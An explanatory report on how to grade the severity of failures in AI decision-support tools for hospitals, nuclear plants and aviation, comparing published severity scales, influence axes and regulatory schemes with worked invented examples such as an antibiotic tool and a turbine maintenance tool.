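# Grading the severity of failures and benefits in AI decision-support systems for safety-critical work

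## Decision-support systems and what it means to grade severity

An AI decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person, who then makes the decision. Clinicians, plant engineers and air crews use such systems in work where their decisions can injure or protect people. Before an organisation relies on one, someone has to judge how bad the result would be if the advice failed, and how much good the advice could do. Regulators and operators commonly record these judgements as grades, such as low, moderate and high, and ask for more evidence and closer oversight as the grade for harm rises.

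Decision-support software leaves the decision and the action to a person. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: it senses its surroundings, interprets the readings, decides on a course of action, and acts. Decision support covers the first two steps and may propose a course of action for the third. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides the range more finely into four levels. At the "information" level, the software retrieves or summarises data and leaves the interpretation to the operator. At the "advice" level, it suggests an action, which the operator must actively accept. The two higher levels are limited control, where the software may, for instance, adjust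 one setting within a preset range without asking, and full autonomy. Decision support covers only the information and advice levels.

A hospital tool might read a patient's notes and laboratory results and recommend tests and treatments, while a doctor places the order. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), such arrangements are already common in imaging and diagnosis, and the practitioner remains responsible for the patient's safety. The National Academies add that this is in tension with most safety-critical engineering, where developers have to show before deployment that a system complies, without relying on a person to step in.

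Bad advice from a decision-support tool can cause harm well beyond the equipment it covers. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a tool that analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant, the part of a nuclear station that turns steam into electricity. The tool recommends which maintenance the operator can drop. If the operator drops a job that mattered, the turbine may trip (shut down automatically) without good cause, and the reactor may trip after it. A failure that looks like a commercial nuisance can therefore affect safety, because every reactor trip places a demand on safety systems that operators try not to stress needlessly.

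### Hazard, harm, severity, likelihood and risk

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a circumstance that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching nose-down without a command (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. Likelihood is the frequency or probability of the harm, and risk combines severity with likelihood. Analysts usually grade severity by the worst credible outcome, which is the most serious harm that could realistically follow.

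Bloomfield and Rushby stress that hazards lie in a system's environment, so it makes little sense to discuss the safety of software without saying where people will use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A severity grade likewise applies to a specific use. The hospital tool should get a different grade if it recommends drugs in intensive care than if it recommends dates for routine check-ups.

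Severity and likelihood need separate judgements, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hospital tool handles 50,000 patients a year and makes two kinds of mistake. It recommends an unnecessary repeat blood test for one patient in 20, and penicillin despite a recorded allergy for one in 50,000. The first mistake happens 2,500 times a year and means a needle prick and some laboratory time. The second happens about once a year and can kill. If the hospital counts the unnecessary test as 1 unit of harm and the allergic reaction as 2,500, the two risks are equal. Yet it could tolerate the extra blood tests while the developer tunes the software, whereas it would want a hard block on the penicillin error from the first day. If an update raised the rate of the penicillin error to one in 5,000, the risk would be ten times higher but the severity would stay the same.

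The two judgements also rest on different evidence. An allergist can say what penicillin does to an allergic patient without knowing anything about the software. Estimating how often the software will recommend penicillin to allergic patients requires data on how this version behaves with this hospital's patients.

### Errors in the advice and errors in the response

A decision-support system makes an error of commission when it gives harmful advice, and an error of omission when it leaves out a needed warning or action. The same terms apply to the user, who makes an error of commission by following harmful advice and an error of omission by missing something because the system did not flag it.

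| Error | Hospital tool | Power-plant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission in the output | Recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic | Recommends dropping an inspection that the turbine needs |
| Omission in the output | Leaves out a test that would reveal an infection | Gives no warning of a worn bearing |
| Commission by the user | The doctor orders the drug | The engineer drops the inspection |
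| Omission by the user | The doctor never considers the test | The engineer never checks the bearing |

If a tool recommends a drug that the patient is allergic to, the error does no harm if the doctor notices the allergy and orders something else. Uncaught errors, which the user does not detect before acting, matter most for grading. When CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss how to classify an AI tool, they similarly ask whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing fault, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. Omissions are a particular worry because, as Adelard warns, missing information can be substantially harder to spot than incorrect information. For example, a doctor can question a drug shown on the screen but may not notice that the tool left out a test.

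Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead a person to follow bad advice and to overlook whatever the system omitted.

Over-reliance is accepting advice that one should have rejected. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, and Adelard gives the example of a sensor that raises so many false alarms that operators ignore a genuine one.

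### What a grade is for, and who assigns it

A consequence grade rates the severity of the harm a failure could cause. The grade determines how much testing, human checking and regulatory review the system needs. Engineers call this the graded approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes how a regulator might apply it. The regulator first classifies AI systems by their significance to safety and security. Systems involved in critical decisions or control then face stringent requirements and extensive scrutiny, while the rest go through a lighter process. In a hospital, a tool that proposes check-up dates might need only a trial on past records and an occasional audit, while one that proposes drug doses might need independent testing, a second check on each order and a regulator's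 approval.

Some industries attach numbers to the grades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, ties both the rigour of development and the target failure probability to the consequences of a dangerous failure. For a safety function that operates only on demand, the standard's lowest level allows failure on up to one demand in ten, and its highest level on fewer than one in 10,000. Aviation targets are much stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a failure probability below one in a billion per hour as an example of what an assurance case for a critical system may have to support. They also warn that developers cannot reach that level just by working harder at the methods that produce everyday reliability. Critical systems need different methods of development and justification, so grading a system too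 low can leave it with the wrong kind of evidence as well as too little.

Developers, operators and regulators all help assign the grade. The developer knows the software and is usually the first to analyse its hazards. With a general-purpose AI model, however, the original developer does not know where the model will be used, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the specific application must analyse the hazards. In nuclear power, the burden of proof rests on the operator. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC would expect an operator who wants AI advice in a control room to find the standards that apply, identify where they fall short and deal with the remaining risk. The regulator sets the rules and reviews the result. The National Academies observe that the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in development, whereas the US road-vehicle regulator more often does so near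 the end. A developer or operator saves money if the grade is low, which is a good reason for someone else to check it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, how much risk people should tolerate at a given severity is a social and political question, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

### Where severity classes came from

Severity classes predate AI. In 1949 the US military issued MIL-P-1629, a procedure for what engineers now call failure mode and effects analysis. The analyst lists each way a part can fail, traces the effect on the whole system and ranks the failures by severity. In 1969 the US Department of Defense published MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard that sorted hazards into severity classes from negligible to catastrophic. A 1977 revision added classes for probability.

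The nuclear industry went furthest in quantifying likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to a 1975 NRC study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forward from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. In information security, FIPS 199, a US federal standard from 2004, grades the impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and leaves likelihood for a separate assessment.

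Failure analysis of this kind works best when the analyst can list in advance how things fail. A pump, for example, can leak, seize or fail to start, and plants record how often each happens. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear analysts draw their probabilities from historical data, component tests and expert judgement, and they also run a deterministic analysis that uses a limited set of scenarios and no probabilities.

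AI advice is hard to fit into this scheme for several reasons. Nobody can write down the right answer for every input. If they could, Adelard remarks, a conventional program would probably do the job. Without a complete specification, there is no complete list of failures. Engineers cannot readily trace a wrong answer to a defective part and replace it, and retraining the model to correct one error changes its behaviour on other inputs, often for the worse. Language models can also give wrong answers that are fluent and plausible. These problems affect severity grading less than they affect estimates of likelihood. An analyst who cannot predict which patients will receive bad advice can still ask what the worst credible advice would do to one of them. But as the turbine example shows, the analyst may look for the harm in the wrong place.

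### The missing failure probability

Likelihood is harder to grade than severity. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that nobody yet had a method for estimating numerically how likely an AI component is to fail as part of a larger system. The error rates that developers often publish are measured on chosen test cases, so they predict failures in service only if the cases in service resemble those in the test.

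Testing also takes a very large number of cases at the low failure rates that critical work requires. If a component fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure probability is below a target *p*, testers need enough cases to bring that chance under 5 per cent, or roughly 3/*p*. A target of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 consecutive correct answers, and a target of one in a million takes about three million.

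Even with a test of that size, the formula's result may not hold for AI advice. Adelard notes that in most applications a person has to define or review the correct answer for each test case, which is impractical on a large scale. Real operating data contain few plant faults or sensor failures, although the advice may matter most at those moments. Any change to the training data or the model is likely to require complete revalidation, in which case earlier tests would no longer count. Some models attach a confidence score to each answer, but Adelard finds little evidence that these scores match the probability that the answer is right, and advises against relying on them in operation.

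Adelard's report, dated March 2026, is the most direct later check on this position. It concludes that developers cannot at present show AI components to be as reliable as regulators expect conventional technology to be. This claim is somewhat narrower than the 2024 one because it leaves room for useful estimates at modest levels of reliability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the nuclear method to AI, but its framework produces risk bands with documented assumptions, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains, rather than point probabilities derived from failure records. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project saw value in AI for real-time monitoring but found technical justification a challenge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. Research continues on estimating the performance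 of safety-relevant machine-learning components, for example in *CUBICS* (2026).

The NRC was more optimistic. It examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and reported in October 2024 that the existing framework was generally sufficient to accommodate AI. That finding concerns the rules, and a particular AI component may still lack the evidence to satisfy them.

When the probability of failure is unavailable, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise developers to ask whether the consequences of failure are tolerable, or whether another independent and sufficiently reliable system can manage them. The decision then depends more heavily on the severity grade. A cautious reviewer of the hospital tool would assume that it will eventually recommend penicillin for an allergic patient, and would ask what could prevent the patient from receiving it. One safeguard is a conventional software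 rule that checks every order against the allergy list. Engineers can test this rule by ordinary methods, and it can stop the order whatever the AI recommends, provided the allergy is on the list.

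## How the consequence of a failure is graded

Regulators in aviation, defence and medicine describe the grading of consequences in different terms, but the procedure comes down to five steps:

1. State the decision that the tool supports.
2. List the ways in which the advice can fail.
3. Trace each failure to its worst credible outcome.
4. Note which independent defences would still stop the harm.
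5. Assign the level.

### From the decision to the harm

The decision has to be specific enough to trace. "Recommends an antibiotic and a dose to a doctor on a general ward, who will order it within the hour" specifies a user, a place and a time limit, while "Helps doctors treat infections" is too broad. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, offers a template for such statements in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81. The template covers the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, inputs and outputs, and how the output contributes to the final decision. IMDRF also advises assessing each function of a product separately, so a hospital that buys one tool may need several grades for it.

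Whatever happens inside an AI model, its advice can fail the user in only a few ways. It can be wrong, missing, late or easy to misread. The second step therefore does not require a list of every input on which the model will go wrong. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that the systems of large aircraft are safe, takes the same approach to equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can endanger an aircraft near the ground. The software may be complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of windshear prediction.

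For an invented antibiotic tool, the first four steps might produce this:

| Failure | What happens | Worst credible outcome | Defence independent of the tool and the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The tool recommends penicillin for an allergic patient | Death from an allergic reaction | The ordering software checks the allergy list |
| Missing | The tool gives no warning when test results point to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection | Death from untreated sepsis | Nurses routinely measure pulse, temperature and blood pressure |
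| Late | The advice arrives after the doctor has left, and the first dose waits until morning | Death or organ damage | The same routine measurements |
| Misread | The doctor takes the total daily dose for a single dose | Permanent hearing loss or kidney damage | The ordering software enforces a maximum dose |

The misread dose belongs in the table even though the number on the screen was correct, because a clearer display could have prevented the error.

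The analyst traces a failure by repeatedly asking what would happen next. IMDRF suggests asking whether the wrong output would put the patient on a path to later harm, and whether harm could follow at once or long afterwards. It also suggests asking whether the user has time to review the basis for the output, and whether the tool is a single point of failure, meaning that nothing else would prevent the harm if it failed.

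### Which defences count

Regulators differ on how far a defence should lower the grade, but the difference is smaller in practice. IMDRF advises manufacturers to categorise risk before adding any risk controls. The FAA lets applicants consider anything that would alleviate a failure, such as an unaffected system that performs a similar function. However, one of IMDRF's worked examples is a tool that flags patients who may have prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes, which it rates as less risky partly because routine care gives doctors other data that could reveal the condition.

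A reasonable rule is to count a defence if it existed before the tool and the fault that spoils the advice cannot also disable it. The maximum-dose limit in the ordering software meets both conditions. A warning label that the developer adds does not count, because it arrives with the tool. The analyst should consider it later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A second AI model that reviews the first one's advice may not count either, since two models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. The FAA similarly requires that no common cause defeat both an aircraft component and the arrangement that contains its failure.

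The analyst should also record what the grade would be without any defences. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, calls the first assessment of a hazard its initial risk and keeps it as a fixed baseline. If the hospital later replaces its ordering software and loses the dose limit, reviewers can use the baseline to see how much the grade depended on that limit.

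At this stage, a failure's grade should not be lowered because the user might catch it. A doctor may well notice a bad recommendation, but nobody knows how often until someone measures it, and the tool may make the doctor check less carefully. Some failures also leave the user nothing to check. The prediabetes software shows clinicians only the patients whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A clinician can review every one of them carefully and still not learn of a patient the software wrongly left out.

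The FAA gives credit for crew action, but only under certain conditions. The applicant must verify that the aircraft indicates the failure to the crew, that the crew will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable prospect of responding correctly in time. The applicant must also work out what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. Wrong advice from an AI tool would seldom meet these conditions, because it usually arrives with no sign that anything has failed; a wrong dose, for example, looks much like a right one. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to quantify crew errors. Similarly, the Department of Defense tells programmes to avoid relying solely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for hazards in its top two severity categories.

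### Four published scales

The final step is to grade the consequence on a scale. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2004, grades the impact of an information-security breach as low, moderate or high. The impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to individuals. It is moderate if the effect would be serious, which includes significant harm to individuals but excludes deaths and serious life-threatening injuries. It is high if the effect would be severe or catastrophic, which includes deaths, life-threatening injuries, and an organisation's inability to perform one of its primary functions.

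NIST has organisations grade confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. For each of the three, the system takes the highest grade of any information it holds, a rule called the high-water mark. In NIST's example of a control system at a power plant, sensor data rate high for integrity and availability while administrative records rate low, so the whole system rates high on both. NIST wrote the standard for security breaches, but separate grades also suit advice, because wrong advice resembles a loss of integrity and missing or late advice resembles a loss of availability. The high-water mark also applies to advice, so the antibiotic tool gets the grade of its worst row, even if the allergy check makes another row less worrying.

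NIST gives no figures for "minor", "significant" or "major" and expects each organisation to apply the definitions in its own context. Clayton State, a US university, found that the federal definitions did not suit its scale and wrote its own, according to its *FIPS 199* page.

MIL-STD-882E gives explicit thresholds. A mishap falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria:

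- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental impact, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
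- Negligible: an injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal environmental impact, or a loss below $100,000.

The money thresholds are policy choices, and the 2012 edition raised them. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a defence-purchasing reference site, lists a version dated September 2023, so users should check the figures against the current text.

Aviation has five classes, each with a limit on how often a failure of that severity may occur:

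| Class | Typical effects | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a workload too heavy for the crew to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
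| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A low probability is not enough for the catastrophic class. The applicant must also show that no single failure can cause the outcome.

The fourth scale starts from the patient's situation, which IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12, classes as critical, serious or non-serious. According to the unofficial paraphrase in rapath's *Software & SaMD Classification*, a guide to Canadian practice, a critical situation is immediately life-threatening or could result in irreversible injury. A serious one could result in a significant clinical intervention or a significant change in care, and a non-serious one is not immediately life-threatening. N12 then combines the situation with the significance of the software's information to assign one of four categories.

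The scales convert only roughly:

| Scale | Low | Moderate | High | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Limited effect | Serious effect, no threat to life | Severe or catastrophic effect, including death | Has no money thresholds and covers security breaches only |
| MIL-STD-882E | Negligible | Marginal, and critical if no life is in danger | Critical with life-threatening injuries, and catastrophic | Critical straddles two levels |
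| Aviation | No safety effect, minor | Major | Hazardous, catastrophic | Separates one death from several, and counts lost safety margin as harm |
| IMDRF N12 | Non-serious | Serious | Critical | Describes the patient's condition, not the harm from a failure |

If bad advice kills one airline passenger, the outcome is high under FIPS 199 and catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, but it can be only hazardous in aviation, where the allowed probability for a catastrophic failure is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one. An injury that leaves someone permanently unable to work but never endangers their life is catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, yet moderate under the literal wording of FIPS 199. N12 fits this comparison least well, because a tool can work in a critical situation even though its failure might do little harm, as with one that sorts intensive-care notes by date.

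An organisation that borrows a severity scale should write the outcome beside the level, as in "High: one patient could die", because a reviewer learns much less from "high" alone.

### Grading the turbine maintenance tool

The maintenance tool that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe is a test case for these scales because its failure would not obviously harm anyone. The three regulators discuss it under AI failures that have little or no direct effect on safety.

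The tool helps decide which maintenance jobs to drop. The turbine plant is not a safety system, so an analyst who looks only at the equipment will see a repair bill and some lost electricity, and will give the tool a low severity grade.

The same types of failure apply here. The tool might recommend dropping an inspection that matters, or fail to warn about a part that needs more attention. It might deliver its analysis after the operator has finalized the maintenance schedule, or a planner might read "defer" as "cancel". Any of these could leave a worn part or a drifting sensor in service and start the chain of turbine and reactor trips.

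The reactor's protection is a strong defence that does not rely on the maintenance tool, and if it works nobody gets hurt. That is a good reason not to grade the tool high, but extra trips still raise the risk. The yearly frequency of accidents that begin with a trip is the number of trips a year multiplied by the chance that the protection fails on any one of them. If a plant has one trip a year and that chance is one in 100,000, bad maintenance advice that adds a second trip each year doubles the accident frequency to two in 100,000 a year, even though the safety systems have not changed.

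The trip's grade depends on the scale. The aviation classes would cover it, because a failure that significantly reduces safety margins is major even if nobody gets hurt. Under MIL-STD-882E, a trip that breaks nothing might be graded negligible, because the standard's definition of monetary loss lists repairs, clean-up, injuries, liabilities and fines but not lost production. Under FIPS 199, borrowed from information security, the trip might be graded moderate or even high simply because the plant stops generating electricity for a time.

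The most defensible grade for the tool is moderate, because of the lost safety margin. The grade would rise to high if the operator also used the tool to plan maintenance of the safety systems. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list such planning among the uses in which an AI failure could significantly affect safety. To avoid the original mistake, an analyst should trace the effects of the advice beyond the equipment it concerns to the systems that would have to respond.

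### Harm that comes through information

The turbine maintenance tool does harm only through what people do with its advice. N81 is largely about this kind of harm, and it draws attention to information-related hazards such as delayed, inappropriate or erroneous information. IMDRF had observed in 2014 that the rules at the time for medical device software focused largely on software built into hardware, and on physical concerns such as the energy or substances a device sends into the body.

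IMDRF counts reduced effectiveness as harm, as well as injury, an idea it takes from cybersecurity. Care becomes less effective when the data that people or devices need are inadequate, incorrect, missing or mistimed. Software that biases a hospital's decisions does harm in this sense even if nobody can trace an injury to it. IMDRF's examples of severity also go beyond immediate injury to include reduced life expectancy, psychological injury and unnecessary invasive tests.

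Because there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of software failure, IMDRF suggests setting it to 1 and estimating, where possible, the other factors that lead to harm. For example, if the hospital's allergy list omits one allergy in 50, the ordering software will miss about one in 50 of the antibiotic tool's penicillin recommendations for allergic patients. Engineers can estimate the omission rate by auditing the list.

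The severity of a failure may depend more on whether patients have an alternative to the tool than on how serious their disease sounds. IMDRF compares two uses of software that provides therapy for pain. Cancer patients use it alongside prescribed painkillers during chemotherapy, while osteoarthritis patients use it because they cannot take other pain relief. IMDRF considers that the risk could be higher for the osteoarthritis patients, because they have no alternative if the software fails.

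A grade can also go out of date. IMDRF advises revisiting the characterisation when the manufacturer updates the software or changes its scope or documentation. Retraining a model for the same job usually leaves the grade unchanged, but extending the antibiotic tool from adults to newborns changes the worst credible outcome, because a newborn may not survive a dosing error that an adult would. A new data source may also add hazards. In another of IMDRF's examples, software measures the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. If it takes readings from a consumer wearable instead of a regulated medical device, the developer may not control how the wearable performs.

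In N12, IMDRF notes that manufacturers often leave users to install updates. Two hospitals with the same product may therefore be running different versions and need different grades, so each hospital has to know which version it is running.

### Worst credible and typical outcomes

Analysts can disagree about which outcome is the "worst credible" one, as the prediabetes tool shows. IMDRF judges that the tool's output is unlikely to cause death or irreversible deterioration, because prediabetes comes before the disease, the review is not urgent, and routine care offers other chances to notice the condition. That reasoning fits the typical missed patient, but a missed patient could also develop diabetes, go undiagnosed for years and lose their sight. Each step is plausible, so a strict analyst would grade the tool moderate or high. IMDRF acknowledges that harm could occur long after the tool's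 use, but concludes that the risks may not have a notably high impact.

If analysts always grade a failure by the worst chain of events, most clinical tools will receive high severity grades, which will no longer help a hospital decide where to concentrate its testing, but if they grade the typical outcome, the grades will not reflect rare deaths. Under the FAA's strict standard, an applicant may treat a failure as unforeseeable only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude unequivocally that it would not occur. The applicant may not use probability calculations to make that case.

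For decision support, it is safer to grade a failure by its worst credible outcome and record the typical outcome beside it. Anyone who later estimates the risk must not confuse the two. Suppose the prediabetes tool misses 200 patients a year, and one in 100 of them suffers serious complications that earlier treatment would have prevented. Someone who assumes the worst outcome for every miss will predict 200 serious harms a year, when the correct figure is two.

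### Long chains and small harms

Indirect harm has no natural end point. A needless scan takes up an appointment that another patient needed, so the person harmed may be someone the tool never assessed. The FAA deals with a similar problem by having applicants consider ground crew and mechanics as well as the people on board. Analysts cannot follow every consequence indefinitely, but they can at least trace each one until it reaches an injury or an independent defence, and record why they stopped there.

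Severity classes also describe one event at a time, which makes it hard to compare many small harms with one large one. The Department of Defense combines severity and probability in a matrix, and rates both a frequent negligible mishap and an improbable catastrophic one as medium. The two may call for different responses, as with the needless blood tests and the penicillin error earlier.

Small harms can also add up to a more serious one. The FAA warns that failures classed individually as minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Suppose a monitoring tool raises 300 needless alerts a day on one ward, and a nurse takes two minutes to dismiss each. One alert is negligible, but all 300 take up ten hours of nursing time a day. Staff who are used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss a real one. On the aviation scale, a workload so heavy that the crew can't perform its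 tasks reliably is itself hazardous. The analyst should therefore list the total burden of alerts as a separate failure, with its own worst credible outcome.

### One model at many sites

A common-cause failure occurs when several things fail for one shared reason. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say this could happen with AI systems installed at several reactor sites. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent, and its list of possible common causes includes design errors and sensors that feed several systems. Software is especially exposed because, as IMDRF notes in N12, copies can spread widely and beyond the manufacturer's control, and manufacturers distribute updates rapidly and in bulk.

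When hospitals share a model, a failure can become more severe without changing the average number of hospitals affected, which makes the effect easy to miss. Suppose 20 hospitals each use a different tool, and each tool has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of developing a serious fault. On average, 0.2 hospitals a year will have a faulty tool. The chance that at least one hospital is affected in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the chance that all 20 are affected is practically zero. If all 20 instead use the same model, and any fault affects every copy, the average is still 0.2, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 20 have the fault at once. A hospital in trouble could not then rely on a neighbour whose tool still worked.

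Sharing a model also has advantages, because twenty hospitals will see a rare error sooner than one would, and a single correction can reach them all. A fault rarely affects every hospital equally, since their patients and data differ. But a hospital that grades only the harm to its own patients will miss the combined outcome across all hospitals, so the developer or the regulator, who can see every installation, has to grade that separately.

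The published scales are of limited use for grading failures by the number of deaths. MIL-STD-882E puts one death and 50 deaths in the same category, and the aviation classes separate one death from two but don't distinguish between higher numbers. The grader should therefore record how many sites share the model and how far a single update reaches. IMDRF suggests describing that reach as patient-specific, clinic-specific, regional, national or international.

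Similarly, if ten stations use the turbine tool and it recommends dropping the same inspection at each, similar parts could start to fail around the same time, and the electricity grid could lose several reactors within days. The failure would then deserve a high consequence grade for the ten stations together, even if a moderate grade was right for each alone.

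## How the human role changes the grade

A consequence grade does not account for the person who receives the advice. Most published schemes do so through a second axis, influence, which is how much the decision depends on the tool's output rather than on other evidence. Some also factor in whether a person has the time and means to check the output before acting. Two tools with the same worst credible outcome can then receive different levels, with lighter testing and review for the one that people can check.

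### Influence in medical software

IMDRF's N12 combines the patient's situation (critical, serious or non-serious) with the use that people will make of the software's output:

- Inform: the output sets out options or gathers information, and does not trigger any immediate or near-term action.
- Drive: the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of a disease.
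- Treat or diagnose: the output leads to immediate or near-term action, as when software detects a disease or delivers therapy through a connected device.

| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. Each step down in seriousness or influence lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I. One step of influence therefore counts as much as one step of seriousness. This is a convention and may not match the harm a real tool does.

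In IMDRF's examples, software that maps the structure of a skin lesion and identifies it as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs a skin lesion and monitors its growth, to supplement what the clinician already knows, is in category III. The hypothetical antibiotic tool from the previous section guides the next treatment of patients who may have sepsis, so it would also be in category III. A version that only listed the antibiotics a guideline allows would drop to category II, although a doctor in a hurry might choose the first drug shown by either version.

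N12 takes account of the user's ability to check the output when it classifies the patient's situation. IMDRF notes that a critical situation may be too urgent for the user to reflect on the output, whereas in a serious one the user can normally detect a wrong recommendation. If lay people use the software in a serious situation without professional support, IMDRF treats the situation as critical.

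The category depends only on the two axes, as the manufacturer describes them in its statement of intended use. How far users rely on the output does not affect it, although IMDRF lists reliance among the factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients. A tool that its maker describes as informing doctors stays in the lower category even if every doctor on the ward follows it. N12 is a common vocabulary for regulators and has no legal force of its own.

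### Model influence and decision consequence

ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, has a similar scheme for computer simulations used to support medical devices. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), borrows the standard's main concepts for AI models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance does not cover drug discovery or office work such as drafting a submission.

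FDA defines model influence as the contribution of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence as the significance of the adverse outcome if the decision is wrong, whatever part the model played. FDA asks drug companies to rate the two separately and then combine them into a model risk of low, medium or high. Decision consequence is a little broader than severity, because FDA recommends that companies also consider how probable the adverse outcome is.

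FDA works through two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed as an inpatient for 24 hours of observation after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model's influence is high because it alone determines who goes home. The consequence of an error is also high because a misclassified participant could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment. Together, these make the model risk high.

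Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses. An AI system inspects images of every vial to check how full it is. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

Suppose a fault underfills one vial in 100, the AI misses it, and the manufacturer measures the volume in 20 vials from the batch. The chance that all 20 are correctly filled is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the batch would usually pass. The same sample would reveal a machine that underfilled every vial. To judge how far other evidence lowers a model's influence, a reviewer therefore has to ask which of the model's errors that evidence can detect.

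The rating determines how much a company has to show. FDA may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for a full account of the design, data, training and evaluation, and it expects stricter performance criteria.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The timetable has become harder to predict since then. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, though the acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority.

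### Time to verify in nuclear power

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by the significance of a failure and by the AI's autonomy, which gives four regions:

| Effect of an AI failure on safety or security | A person decides with the AI's help | The AI decides, with or without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal or none | Region one | Region two |
| Could be significant | Region three | Region four |

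The turbine maintenance tool falls in region one if the assessor considers only its direct effects. A tool that helps plan the maintenance of safety systems falls in region three, and an algorithm that optimises reactor control or protection falls in region four.

The three regulators separate regions three and four by whether a person has time to verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region three there is time, and the regulators call for a robust verification process because a hidden error could significantly affect safety. In region four, a person might in principle be able to verify the output, but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

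More autonomous systems usually leave people less time to verify their output, but decision support can also leave too little time, even though a person makes the decision. For example, a control-room tool might tell operators which valve to close during a fast-moving fault. The operators make the decision, which points to region three. But if they have 30 seconds to act and a proper check takes five minutes, they cannot verify the advice, which points to region four. It is safer to classify the tool by the time available, because the operators' formal authority doesn't help them detect a wrong answer.

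The labels on the autonomy axis come from the NRC's AI strategic plan of 2023, NUREG-2261, which sets out five levels:

- Level 0: the plant does not use AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI assists people with work that would not affect plant safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: AI makes decisions and conducts operations under human oversight.
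- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates without relying on human intervention.

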